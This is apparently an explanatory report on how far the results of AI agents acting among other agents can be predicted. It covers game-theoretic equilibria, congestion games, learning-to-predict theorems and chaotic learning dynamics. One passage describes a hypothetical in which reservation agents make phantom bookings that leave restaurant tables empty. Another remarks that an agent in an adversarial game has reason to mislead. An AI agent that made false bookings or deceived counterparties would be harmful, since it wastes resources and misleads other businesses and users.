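# Predicting outcomes when AI agents act among other agents whose choices are unknown

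## How an agent's results come to depend on other agents' unknown choices

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions towards a goal. Most agents in commercial use today combine a large language model, a program trained on text, with software that lets the model act. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes how such agents work in a loop. They plan a step, take it with the tools available, observe the outcome and repeat. The tools may include a web browser, a payment account or a company's records. Other people's agents use the same shops, booking systems and networks, so the same step can help, fail or do harm depending on what those agents do, which the developer often cannot predict.

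Firms rarely set out to create this dependence. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026 and found that few deliberately connect agents to one another, and that most customer-facing agents have narrow tasks and strict limits. But consumers' own agents had begun to use the same services. In early 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which announced a survey of multi-agent risks, had pointed out that developers build and test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact.

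### Games, best responses and equilibria

This report uses terms from game theory, the mathematics of interdependent choice. A *payoff* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for an agent or for the person it serves. A *game* is a situation in which each agent's payoff depends on the choices of several agents, and a *counterparty* is any other agent whose choices affect the results of the agent under study. A *strategy* is a rule that fixes what an agent does in each situation it may meet. An agent's *best response* is the strategy that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. An *equilibrium* (or Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash) is a set of strategies in which each agent's strategy is a best response to the rest, so no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy.

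*Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2015) gives an example in which Ann chooses up or down and Bob chooses left or right. Each gets 1 if the result is up-left or down-right, and 0 otherwise. Both of the winning combinations are equilibria. Ann knows the rules, the payoffs and the equilibria, but she can't tell what to do because she doesn't know what Bob will do. Game theorists call this *strategic uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about what other agents will choose rather than about a fact of nature.

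Some philosophers deny that other agents' choices call for special treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* quotes Robert Stalnaker, for whom the acts of other agents are facts about an uncertain world, like natural disasters, and a decision-maker assigns probabilities to them as to anything else. This is hard to fault as an account of how to choose once one has the probabilities, but getting them is difficult. *Game Theory* describes a traveller who must cross a river by one of three bridges. One is safe, falling rocks kill 10% of those who use the second, and cobras kill 20% of those who use the third. The traveller can count rock-falls for a while, and the rocks will not change their pattern because someone is counting, so the safe bridge is plainly best. Adding a pursuer with a gun, who will wait at one bridge, changes the answer even though the bridges stay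 the same, because the pursuer can reproduce any argument for a particular bridge. At the equilibrium both choose at random, and algebra shows that the traveller takes the safe bridge least often, about 30% of the time, and survives with a probability of about 60%.

### From a fixed environment to a Markov game

Engineers who train agents by trial and error usually describe the world as a *Markov decision process*. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. The agent seeks the largest expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less. P does not depend on the agent's strategy, and under that condition at least one strategy is best from every state.

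In a *Markov game* the next state depends on everybody's actions, so the probability becomes P(s′ | s, a, b), where b stands for the actions of all the counterparties, and each agent has rewards of its own. A sum connects the two models. If the counterparties take actions b in state s with probability σ(b | s), the agent under study faces

P̃(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b σ(b | s) × P(s′ | s, a, b).

As long as σ stays fixed, the agent again faces a Markov decision process. Its developer can train and test it against P̃ as it would in any other environment, but the results depend on σ.

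Littman's *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994) showed how much an agent's results can depend on its opponents, using a toy soccer game on a four-by-five grid. One program learned for a million steps against an opponent that moved at random. The same program, unchanged, then won 99.4% of its games against that opponent, 26.1% against an opponent with simple hand-written rules, and none against a program that had learned specifically to beat it. A success rate for an agent acting among other agents is therefore incomplete without a description of those agents.

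### Who is there, what they do, and how they respond

A developer can fail to know σ in three ways. The first is not knowing whose actions belong in b. For example, a business may use a support agent to handle refund disputes from anyone who writes in. Reid and colleagues note that a growing share of those who write in are agents or AI browsers acting for consumers. *Your next customer may be an AI agent. Is your business ready?* (Wilson, 2026) points to ChatGPT Wallet, a feature OpenAI introduced in November 2026, through which agents help users choose products and complete purchases. A support agent that passed its tests on messages from people may now be dealing with a person, that person's agent, or five hundred copies of one agent. Game theorists class this as ignorance about the structure of the game, which comes before any question of strategy.

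In other cases the developer knows which agents take part but not what strategies they follow. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had three or four language-model agents decide each round whether to request a unit of a shared resource that could serve only one or two of them. Each agent knew the number of players, the capacity and recent demand, but not the others' instructions or strategies. Demand exceeded capacity in more than half of the rounds, whereas agents that each tossed a suitably weighted coin would have caused overload in roughly 26% to 31%. Mori and Johnson attribute this to the agents reasoning similarly about the same history and so making the same choice at the same time. The groups were tiny and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems, but the same mechanism could operate in any group of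 agents that reason alike.

The hardest case is when counterparties change their strategies in response to the agent, so that σ depends on the strategy the developer is about to release. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes an imagined Friday evening in San Francisco, where three competing reservation agents learn to make phantom bookings to hold seats for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, prices follow the apparent demand, and tables sit empty in fully booked restaurants. A smaller, real example appears in The Business Times' *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?*, in which a columnist's personal agent, Meta's Muse, offers to phone the internet provider and ask for the retention team, in the hope of a lower bill. This may well work while few callers do it, but a provider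 that gets the same request from thousands of agents has good reason to change its offers or answer the calls with its own agent.

Records of past behaviour help with the first two problems, if the developer can get them. They help much less with the last, because they describe a σ that the release will replace. Trivedi and colleagues argue that the gap grows with the agent's ability, because the more aggressively an agent exploits a regularity in others' behaviour, the sooner the others have reason to abandon it.

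The three problems often occur together. *Managing Uncertainty in LLM-based Multi-Agent System Operation* (2026) calls the mixture *interaction uncertainty* and concludes that nobody can analyse such a system's behaviour by studying each part alone. Reid and colleagues conclude the same about failures. For the same reason, agents that are each safe in isolation can form an unsafe group.

### A worked example with two queues

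Suppose one hundred agents each have a job to send to a computing service with two queues. The wait in queue A is 0.1 minutes times the number of agents in it, and the wait in queue B is always 6 minutes. The agents choose at the same moment, without communicating, and each wants the shorter wait.

A developer who tests one agent alone finds that it waits 0.1 minutes at A and 6 minutes at B, and concludes that it should choose A, which is right if it acts alone. If a hundred developers reason this way, all their agents choose A and each waits 10 minutes, 4 minutes longer than at B.

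To find the equilibrium, let n be the number of agents at A. An agent at A waits 0.1n minutes and would wait 6 at B, so it has no reason to leave if n is 60 or less. An agent at B waits 6 minutes and would wait 0.1(n + 1) at A, counting itself, so it has no reason to leave if n is 59 or more. An equilibrium therefore has 59 or 60 agents at A.

| Agents at A | Wait at A (minutes) | Wait at B (minutes) | Average wait of all 100 | Who would gain by switching alone |
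|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 6 | 5.9 | agents at B |
| 30 | 3 | 6 | 5.1 | agents at B |
| 60 | 6 | 6 | 6 | nobody |
| 100 | 10 | 6 | 10 | agents at A |

Situations like this, in which how well a resource serves each agent depends on how many agents use it, are *congestion games*. Rosenthal proved that every congestion game has at least one equilibrium in which no agent randomises. *A Framework for Exploring Social Interactions in Multiagent Decision-Making for Two-Queue Systems* (2026) applies this result to two identical queues, where the equilibria are the splits in which the queue lengths differ by at most one agent. In our example, the equilibrium is of limited use as a forecast because it fixes how many of the hundred agents go to queue A but not which ones, leaving about 3 × 10²⁸ possible arrangements. It also doesn't explain how agents that cannot talk would arrive at any one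 of them. The outcome is also poor, because the average wait is the same as it would be without queue A, while sending only 30 agents there would cut it to 5.1 minutes.

In another equilibrium, each agent chooses A at random with probability 59/99, or about 0.596. An agent then expects 6 minutes at either queue, so it has no reason to prefer one. The number of agents at A now varies from run to run, where a *run* is one complete play.

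The example comes from an economics puzzle in Arthur (1994), *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, in which 100 people decide each week whether to visit a bar that is pleasant only if fewer than 60 come. They know only past attendance. No forecasting rule can be right if everyone uses it, because if everyone expects a quiet evening, everyone goes. Public forecasts have the same problem, because the agents they predict can see them and react.

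### What a prediction can be about

"What will happen at the queues?" can be a question about at least four things: the course of a single run, the spread of outcomes over many runs, a long-run average, or a bound that no outcome will cross. Some of these are much harder to determine than others.

In Arthur's simulations, each visitor had a handful of simple rules for predicting attendance, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and acted on whichever had recently been most accurate. Average attendance settled at 60 in all the experiments, but weekly attendance kept fluctuating and the set of rules in use never stopped changing. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) describes the same pattern, an average near the threshold with large swings around it. Arthur's simulation involved no chance once it had started,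 so someone who knew every visitor's rules and the starting figures could have computed each week's attendance exactly. Without that information, an outsider could predict little beyond the average.

An accurate average can also be useless for predicting any single round. Suppose all one hundred agents follow the rule "choose A if the wait there was under 6 minutes last time, otherwise B". If everyone starts at A, the numbers there run 100, 0, 100, 0. The average is 50, though there are never 50 agents at A, and the average wait is 8 minutes, worse than always using B. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), an experiment with two simulated roads, avoids this problem by measuring how far each round departs from an even split. The average travel time in a round is 60 + 160(p − ½)² minutes, where p is the share of commuters on one road. If all commuters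 switched roads together every round, each road's long-run share would be exactly half, but every trip would take 100 minutes instead of the 60 it would take with an even split.

The spread depends on whether the agents' choices are correlated, which tests of a single agent don't measure. If the hundred agents randomise independently with probability 0.596, about 19 runs in 20 have between 50 and 69 agents at A. If they are copies that all make the same random choice, the average number at A is still 59.6, but each run ends with either all 100 there or none, and the standard deviation rises from about 5 to about 49. Measuring a spread takes many runs. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, ran 1,080 group games among ten copies of one small model, with 12 runs for each setting, and list the sample size as a limitation.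 Twelve runs can give a usable average, but an accident that happens in 5% of runs is more likely than not to be absent from all twelve.

A developer can bound an agent's wait without knowing σ. Whatever the other 99 agents do, an agent at A waits at most 10 minutes and an agent at B waits exactly 6, so a developer who cares only about the worst case chooses B and gives up the chance of a shorter wait. Littman based the soccer programs' second training method on this idea, judging each strategy by its result against the opponent that does best against it. In theory, the resulting strategy at least breaks even against any opponent. The two programs trained this way won 35.0% and 37.5% of their games against opponents trained to beat them. They fell short of breaking even because they had not fully learned that strategy after a million steps.

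Different kinds of evidence about AI agents support different kinds of prediction. Proofs mostly give bounds, or averages that hold under stated assumptions about how the agents learn. Calculations and simulations can give the full distribution of outcomes for an assumed population of agents, and controlled experiments can do the same for the agents they include. Field records of deployed agents usually cover a single run, so they don't show how else it might have gone.

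## What has been proved about learning to predict other reasoning agents

Counterparties are hardest to predict when they change their strategies in response to the agent. Game theorists have studied this case by assuming all the agents learn about one another at the same time. They have proved that such agents learn to predict one another under some conditions and fail to do so under others.

### The grain of truth

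Kalai and Lehrer (1993) proved the main positive result in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*. In their model, the same agents play the same game infinitely many times, and each agent knows its own payoffs. Each agent starts with a *prior belief*, which assigns a probability to each strategy the others might be using. After every round, it updates this belief by Bayes' rule, which shifts probability towards the strategies that better fit the observed actions. It plays a best response to its current belief, giving less weight to later payoffs.

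The result needs one condition, that each agent's prior gives positive probability, however small, to the strategy the other agent actually uses. Kalai and Lehrer, in an earlier two-player version, call this a *grain of truth*. When the condition holds, the agents eventually predict future play accurately, and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

A short calculation shows why a tiny probability is enough. Suppose an agent's prior gives one chance in a million to the counterparty's true strategy, and that strategy involves no randomness. In each round, the agent gives some probability to the action the counterparty then chooses. The product of these probabilities is the probability that the prior gave to the whole sequence of actions. It is always at least one in a million, because the true strategy alone contributes that much. Twenty rounds in which the agent gave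 the actual action a probability of one half or less would reduce the product to 1/1,048,576 or lower, which is below that minimum, so at most nineteen such rounds can occur, however long the game lasts. The calculation doesn't limit when these rounds occur, though, and a counterparty may behave in one way for a thousand rounds and then switch.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the condition with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, an agent scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each agent believes the other will cooperate until some unknown date, which may never come, or until someone defects, and will then defect for ever. The best response to any such belief is to cooperate until the other's defection seems close and then defect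 first, which is a strategy of the same type. Both beliefs therefore contain a grain of truth, and the agents end up either cooperating or defecting for ever.

An outsider cannot predict from the theorem alone which of these will happen, because that depends on the agents' priors. The example also fails if the agents consider tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other's last action. The best response to the enlarged belief is then outside the set of strategies they consider, so their beliefs no longer contain a grain of truth.

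### Nachbar's objection

The economist John Nachbar argued that this fragility is the normal case. Foster and Young explain the objection in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) with the game of matching pennies. Two agents each turn a penny to heads or tails at the same time. The matcher wins if the pennies match, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. If they play for a dollar a round, the only equilibrium is for each to choose heads or tails at random with equal probability.

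Suppose each agent cares only about the current round and believes the other plays heads at some fixed rate, with all rates from 0 to 1 equally likely at the start. By Bayes' rule, a matcher that has seen six heads in ten rounds puts the chance of heads next time at 7/12, so it plays heads for certain. The mismatcher reasons the same way from its own record and also makes a definite choice. Each agent therefore expects the other to choose randomly, although neither does. The rate isn't fixed either, since each agent switches sides when its estimate crosses a threshold. Neither agent's belief includes the strategy the other is using, and playing more rounds doesn't change this.

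Nachbar also proved a general version. It covers repeated games in which, as in matching pennies, no single action is always at least as good as the rest, and an agent that fixes its action in advance can do worse than one that randomises. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, describe it as a conflict between four properties that one might want from a set of strategies:

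- Agents whose beliefs cover the set learn to predict one another.
- The set stays the same under simple changes, such as swapping the names of two actions.
- For every strategy in the set that randomises, the set also contains a deterministic one that only ever takes actions to which the random one gives at least some minimum probability.
- Every agent can always find a nearly best response within the set.

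No set of strategies has all four. This doesn't rule out a cleverer learning method, perhaps one that doesn't use Bayes' rule, but Foster and Young ruled that out for some games.

### Why a good forecast can defeat itself

When two agents play matching pennies for a dollar, neither can foresee the other's next action, but each can foresee the probabilities, which are one half each. That counts as prediction in Foster and Young's sense, so they change the stakes. If both pennies show heads, the mismatcher buys the matcher an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, a milk shake. If the pennies differ, the matcher buys the mismatcher a coke or a bag of chips, depending on who played heads. Each agent knows how much it likes each prize and how much it dislikes paying for one, but does not know the other's tastes.

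Suppose the mismatcher has alternated between tails and heads for ten rounds and has just played heads. The matcher predicts tails and, wanting to match, plays tails for certain. But a mismatcher that forecasts well foresees this and plays heads, so the matcher's forecast is wrong. By the same reasoning, at least one forecast is wrong whenever both agents forecast confidently. Both agents can forecast well only if at least one of them intends to randomise and the other expects it to.

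A perfectly rational agent randomises only when its options are worth exactly the same to it. Let q be the mismatcher's forecast of the probability that the matcher plays heads. Let c be how much the mismatcher prefers drinking a coke to buying a cone, and d how much it prefers eating chips to buying a shake. Playing tails instead of heads then changes its expected payoff by

q × c − (1 − q) × d,

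which is zero only if q = d/(c + d). With c = 3 and d = 2, for example, the forecast must be exactly 0.4.

The mismatcher's forecast can depend only on its initial beliefs and on what the two agents have done so far. After ten rounds, play can have taken 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 different courses, so there are at most that many possible forecasts. Because the agents' tastes were drawn at random from a continuous range before the game began, the probability that d/(c + d) exactly equals any of those forecasts is zero. The same reasoning applies after any number of rounds, so in every round at least one agent is forecasting badly.

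The economist James Jordan first used this argument, in 1993, for agents that care only about the current round. Foster and Young extended it to agents that care about the future. They say that an agent *learns to predict* if its average squared forecast error goes to zero:

(1/T) × Σ |fₜ − sₜ|² → 0 as the number of rounds T grows,

where fₜ is its forecast for round t and sₜ holds the probabilities with which the counterparty really chooses its action in that round. The definition is lenient, since it allows bad forecasts as long as they become rare. It also doesn't ask anyone to guess the result of a coin toss, only the odds.

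Their theorem concerns a game between two agents with finitely many actions, in which one agent's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium gives each action a positive probability. Before play begins, each payoff changes by a small random amount, drawn independently from a continuous distribution on a narrow interval. Both agents know the distribution, but each sees only its own payoffs. The agents are perfectly rational and may discount the future at any rate and forecast by any rule that uses only observed actions. If the interval is narrow enough, then for almost all of the possible resulting payoffs, it is certain that at least one agent never learns to predict and that play does not come close to an equilibrium.

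Patient agents make this harder to prove, because they might settle into conditional patterns that involve no randomness and are predictable for a while. Foster and Young rule this out by supposing that both agents forecast well over a long stretch of rounds. Each can secure a payoff of about zero by tossing a fair coin every round, and their gains and losses nearly cancel, so neither can expect much more than zero. If one were almost certain to take a particular action, the other would foresee it and gain more than this limit allows. Both must therefore randomise in every round of the stretch. Each must then be exactly indifferent between playing heads throughout and playing tails throughout, but for a long enough stretch the payoffs that allow this again have probability zero.

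A corollary extends the result to any game with finitely many agents and actions, if normally distributed random errors perturb the payoffs. At least one agent then fails to learn with positive probability. Normal errors can be of any size, so there is always some chance that they turn the game into one like matching pennies. This chance could be very small for most games, and the corollary does not quantify it.

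### What an outside observer can still predict

Foster and Young add that their theorem concerns prediction by the agents themselves, and that an outside observer may still find regular averages. They give the example of *fictitious play*. In matching pennies, each agent following this rule assumes that the other will choose heads as often as it has so far, and plays a best response. The long-run frequencies of play converge to those of the equilibrium. The fixed-rate believers in Nachbar's example behave almost the same way. If they play for a dollar, an observer will see each play heads about half the time in the long run. The agents also forecast heads with a probability near one half, but the true probability in each round is 0 or 1, so their squared error in the probability of heads stays near one quarter.

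A developer or regulator is often in the observer's position. They may be able to forecast the average load on a service even when the agents using it cannot forecast one another. In Arthur's bar simulations, for example, average attendance was steady. Steady averages are not guaranteed, however, since some simple learning rules produce cycles or chaos in other games.

The impossibility result also depends on perfect rationality. *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* studies agents whose responses are only approximately optimal. They hold hypotheses about their opponents' strategies, test them often against recent actions, and adopt a new hypothesis when the old one fails. An agent that accepts a loss of up to ε may randomise whenever the expected payoffs of its options differ by no more than ε. In the example above, with c = 3, d = 2 and ε = 0.05, the mismatcher may randomise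 at any forecast between 0.39 and 0.41. A forecast in that interval no longer has probability zero, so this step of Foster and Young's proof does not apply to such agents.

### Restoring the grain of truth with oracles

Trying to answer Nachbar by adding the missing strategies to the agents' beliefs can lead to an endless series of additions, as Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Suppose one agent's best response is missing from the other's belief. If the other agent adds it, its own best response may change to a strategy that the first agent has not considered. If the first agent then adds that strategy, its best response may change again, and so on. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large set of strategies that already contains the best responses to beliefs about the set.

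Computer programs face the same circularity when they try to predict each other by simulation. If program 1 runs a copy of program 2, which runs a copy of program 1, neither ever finishes. The solutions found so far use an *oracle*. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that gives a program answers no ordinary program could compute. The best-known example determines whether any given program eventually stops.

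Leike and colleagues use a *reflective oracle*. A program can query it about whether some program, given a certain input, outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. The program in the query may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the true probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the two are equal, it may answer at random. This last rule avoids a paradox. For example, a program might query the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with a probability above one half, and then do the opposite. A definite yes or no would be wrong, but if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, so the rule allows the random answer.

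Leike and colleagues proved that the set of strategies programs can compute with such an oracle solves the grain of truth problem. The set includes every strategy an ordinary program can compute, and also the best responses of Bayesian agents whose beliefs cover the whole set. This was the first solution for a large set of strategies, and it came 23 years after Kalai and Lehrer's paper.

Leike and colleagues also found that a grain of truth is not enough when the agents do not know what game they are in. In their example, two Bayesian agents play matching pennies without knowing the rules or that another agent exists. Each has a prior that gives a very high probability to never earning anything again if it departs from a particular routine. The matcher repeats heads, heads, tails, and the mismatcher always plays heads. The matcher wins two rounds in three, and both could do better, but neither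 tries anything else, so they never learn that departing from the routine is safe. Agents that explore more avoid this problem. Under a method called *Thompson sampling*, an agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts on it for a while and then draws again. If all the agents do this, the probability that each is playing a nearly best response tends to 1.

Wyeth and colleagues completed the earlier paper's proof for Bayesian agents in a known repeated game. They also explain how the construction avoids the impossibility results. It lacks the third of Nachbar's properties, because its set of strategies contains a random strategy that no deterministic strategy in the set can follow. Foster and Young's argument doesn't apply, because the payoffs can't be arbitrary real numbers and because the oracle influences the agents' beliefs. This influence lets the oracle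 make two actions exactly equal in value, so the agents can randomise as the equilibrium requires.

Meulemans and colleagues let agents predict their own actions as well as their surroundings, so each can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. They prove that such agents converge to a different kind of equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy is best given its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its behaviour is linked to others'. This can change the predicted outcome. When two copies of an agent play a single prisoner's dilemma, both defect in the only Nash equilibrium, but an agent that expects its copy to choose as it does has a reason to cooperate. Their oracle answers questions about the forecasts of a single shared prediction model, which covers programs that use the oracle. All the agents must therefore start from the same prior, and the theory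 only allows them to plan a limited number of steps ahead.

No one can use these constructions as forecasting programs. A reflective oracle can be *limit-computable*, meaning that an ordinary program can produce a series of guesses that converge to its answers, but the program's output never shows how close the guesses are. Leike and colleagues' method fills in a growing table of answers and backtracks whenever the table is inconsistent, so a later step can overturn an earlier answer. With only ten questions, the table can take about 1.3 × 10³⁰ forms. The theorems also give no number of rounds after which the agents will be close to equilibrium.

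Approximation may not help, because Meulemans and colleagues expect any practical version of their agents to lose the grain of truth. Both kinds of construction also require all the agents to consult the same oracle, which amounts to agreeing in advance on how to resolve every case where their predictions depend on each other. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for real agents, though they suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture.

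### Which assumptions hold for language-model agents

Foster and Young's theorem and Kalai and Lehrer's theorem do not apply as stated to language-model agents, because these agents do not compute exact best responses. They usually generate text by sampling each piece from a probability distribution, so an agent may play heads 70% of the time without being indifferent between heads and tails.

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, adapts Kalai and Lehrer's result to an agent that keeps a finite menu of strategies its counterparties might be using, draws one according to its current beliefs and plays a best response to it. If payoffs range from 0 to 1, the agent's expected loss from responding to one draw instead of weighing the whole menu is, by its own beliefs, at most the probability that two separate draws would differ. If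 it gives 90% to one strategy and 10% to another, the loss is at most 1 − 0.9² − 0.1² = 0.18, and at 99% and 1% it is at most about 0.02. As evidence accumulates, the loss disappears and play comes close to a Nash equilibrium.

The proof does not cover games in which every agent would get a worse result by committing to an action that the others can see and respond to than the others could otherwise force on it. Matching pennies is one such game. With a payoff of 1 for winning and 0 for losing, an agent that shows its penny first gets 0, while one that randomises can secure an average of one half. Kang's result and Foster and Young's main theorem therefore cover different games and do not conflict. The proof does cover the two-queue example from the previous section, because an agent that commits to queue B waits 6 minutes, which is also the longest wait the others can force on it.

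The harder assumption to meet is that the menu contains the counterparties' true strategies. If 99 other agents each use one of two known strategies, there are 2⁹⁹, or about 6 × 10²⁹, possible combinations. At the queues, only the number of agents using each strategy would matter, which leaves 100 cases. Kang tested the method with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, playing against copies of itself in five repeated games, and the results agreed with the theory. But Kang had built the menus so that the assumption would hold, so the test shows that the method works with a suitable menu, not that an agent facing strangers would have one.

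A language model does not meet the grain-of-truth condition just by giving some probability to every possible text. The condition requires the probability of the actual sequence of play to stay above some positive floor, however long the game lasts. The fixed-rate believers in Nachbar's example also give some probability to every finite sequence of heads and tails. But their prior gives 20 rounds of strict alternation a probability of about 1 in 3.9 million, and this keeps falling towards zero as the alternation continues.

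The theorems also assume that the same agents interact forever, while many commercial agents deal with a given counterparty only once. A developer may also replace the model behind an agent between interactions. The other agents' beliefs can in principle allow for a replacement, but only if they assign some probability to what the new model will do.

Foster and Young's agents learn only from each other's actions, whereas a deployed agent may be able to read a counterparty's instructions or know which model the counterparty runs on. Suppose the matcher has the mismatcher's model, instructions and record of play. If the mismatcher chooses without randomness, the matcher can run a copy and win every round. If the mismatcher uses random numbers that the matcher can't see, the matcher can estimate the odds of each action by running the copy many times, but can't know the next action. If both agents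 can do this to each other, each has to simulate the other simulating it, and one of them has to stop early and guess.

Knowing only that a counterparty uses the same model is weaker evidence, but still useful. Meulemans and colleagues give agents built on one base model as an example of the similarity their theory relies on. How useful this evidence is depends on the game. In a prisoner's dilemma, expecting a copy to make the same choice can support cooperation. At the two queues, an agent that expects a hundred copies to make the same choice as each other should avoid queue A, but if all of them reason this way, nobody joins A.

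Messages can convey an agent's payoffs, which Foster and Young's agents don't know. For perfectly rational agents that care only about the current round, this would not remove the impossibility, because a finite message can specify payoffs to only so many decimal places, and such an agent randomises only if the forecast is exactly right. For agents that accept small losses, a few decimal places could be enough. But in a game like matching pennies, an agent that reveals its plans gives its opponent an advantage, so it has a reason to mislead. Even an honest announcement of its next move would be a forecast that the opponent could act on.

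## When adapting agents settle, cycle or become chaotic

Many agents track how well each option has worked and shift towards the better ones, without trying to predict what the other agents will do. An outsider who knows how such agents learn can calculate whether their behaviour will settle, and so whether there is a steady state to forecast.

### Learning from past payoffs

Economists often describe this kind of learning with a rule called *experience-weighted attraction*, which Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho introduced as a model of how people learn in games. In a simplified version, each agent keeps a score Q_i, its "attraction" to action i, and updates every score after each round:

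Q_i(t+1) = (1 − α) × Q_i(t) + u_i(t),

where u_i(t) is the average payoff of action i against the others' current strategies. The agent then chooses action i with probability

x_i(t) = exp(βQ_i(t)) / Σ_k exp(βQ_k(t)).

The *memory loss* α is between 0 and 1. At α = 1 only the latest round counts, and at α = 0 all rounds count equally. At α = 0.1 a payoff from ten rounds ago has about 35% of the weight of the latest one. The *intensity of choice* is β. At β = 0 the agent ignores its scores and chooses at random. If one of two actions scores one point higher than the other, the agent chooses it 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99% of the time at β = 5.

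This version of the rule is deterministic because it uses average payoffs. It suits agents that play many rounds between changes of strategy. It also assumes that agents learn the payoffs they would have received from other actions.

### The two queues again

At the two queues from the first section, an agent's payoff is its wait with a minus sign, and the waits are 10x minutes at A and 6 minutes at B, where x is the share of agents at A. If the agents remember only the last round, the share at A in the next round is

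1 / (1 + exp(β(10x − 6))).

If all 100 agents start at A and β = 0.2, the numbers at A in successive rounds are 100, 31, 64, 48, 56, 52, 54 and 53, and they then stay near 53. The learning rule settles there even though it is not a Nash equilibrium, which would have 59 or 60 agents at A. The wait is 5.3 minutes at A and 6 at B, but agents that respond this weakly to the difference still choose the slower queue 47% of the time.

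With β = 1 the agents respond more sharply, and the numbers end up swinging between about 2 and nearly 100. This happens even when they start close to the resting point, which is now about 57.1. Starting from 57 agents, the numbers run 57, 57, 56, 59, 52, 68, 31, 95, 3, 100. Near the resting point, each round reverses the direction of the gap and multiplies its size by about 0.5 when β = 0.2 and by about 2.4 when β = 1. The gap shrinks when β is below about 0.40 and grows when β is above it. The sharper response also raises the agents' average wait from 5.6 minutes to 7.9.

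The swing is a cycle rather than chaos, so anyone who has seen a few rounds can predict the next one. *Unpredictable Dynamics in Congestion Games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under this formula, very large groups of agents without memory either settle or swing between two values, except from a few special starting points.

The calculation assumes that all the agents reconsider at the same time. If a random half reconsider in each round and the rest stay where they are, the numbers settle at about 57 even with β = 1. The swings return when more than about 58% reconsider in each round.

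The same game can become chaotic if the agents have longer memories. The next table shows two runs in which the agents forget nothing (α = 0) and respond very sharply (β = 3.5). One run starts with 50 agents at A and the other with 51. In the rounds omitted from the table, the two runs have nearly the same number of agents at A.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 13 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
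| Agents at A, first run | 50 | 97 | 8 | 86 | 43 | 24 | 7 |
| Agents at A, second run | 51 | 96 | 8 | 85 | 49 | 8 | 85 |

For twelve rounds the runs differ by no more than about six agents, but by round 15 they no longer resemble each other. Bielawski and colleagues proved that games like this become chaotic when β is large enough and the agents remember enough. For queues with a 60% equilibrium share, chaos requires α below one third. If α is above one third, a large enough β produces a swing between two values.

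Their definition of chaos requires a very large set of starting points such that any two runs starting in it repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then separate. In the chaotic cases, the number of distinguishable runs grows in the long term by a factor of at least about 1.6 per round, or about 15,000 over 20 rounds. The theorem does not imply that most starting points lie in the chaotic set, and for some values of β most runs may still end in a regular cycle.

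Full memory keeps the resting point stable up to a β of about 0.83, compared with about 0.40 without memory. But once it becomes unstable, agents with full memory can become chaotic, while agents without memory can only cycle.

### Randomly generated games

The queues are a single game, so they can't show how common chaos is across games. Galla and Farmer (2011) studied that question in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* by generating games at random. Each game had two agents with 50 actions each, and a computer drew the payoffs for every combination of actions before play began. A number Γ set how closely the agents' payoffs agreed. At Γ = −1 one agent's gain is always the other's loss, at Γ = 0 their payoffs are unrelated, and at Γ = 1 they are identical.

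Galla and Farmer simulated values of Γ between −1 and 0. The agents' strategies usually settled when the payoffs were almost completely opposed and the agents forgot quickly, but tended to keep changing when the payoffs were closer to unrelated and the agents had long memories. In the most irregular case, an agent would use an action often for a while and then almost abandon it, with the probability of using it falling as low as 10⁻⁷².

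*The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Galla and Farmer, 2016) extended the work to more agents and to positive values of Γ. When α and β are small, they affect the outcome only through their ratio α/β, which is high for agents that forget quickly or respond weakly.

| Agents' payoffs | Low α/β | High α/β |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed (Γ below 0) | chaos | one resting point |
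| Aligned (Γ above 0) | several resting points | one resting point |

Cycles are common near the boundaries between these regions, especially where Γ is close to 0. The boundaries are blurred because two games drawn with the same settings can behave differently.

Adding agents shrinks the region with a single resting point. When payoffs are unrelated, Sanders and colleagues calculate that p agents settle only if

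α/β > √(e × (p − 1)), where e ≈ 2.718.

The limit is about 1.6 for two agents, 4.9 for ten and 16.4 for a hundred. In a zero-sum game, two agents settle if they forget at all, but three or more can still be chaotic. As the number of agents grows without limit, the unstable region expands to cover all cases with opposed payoffs.

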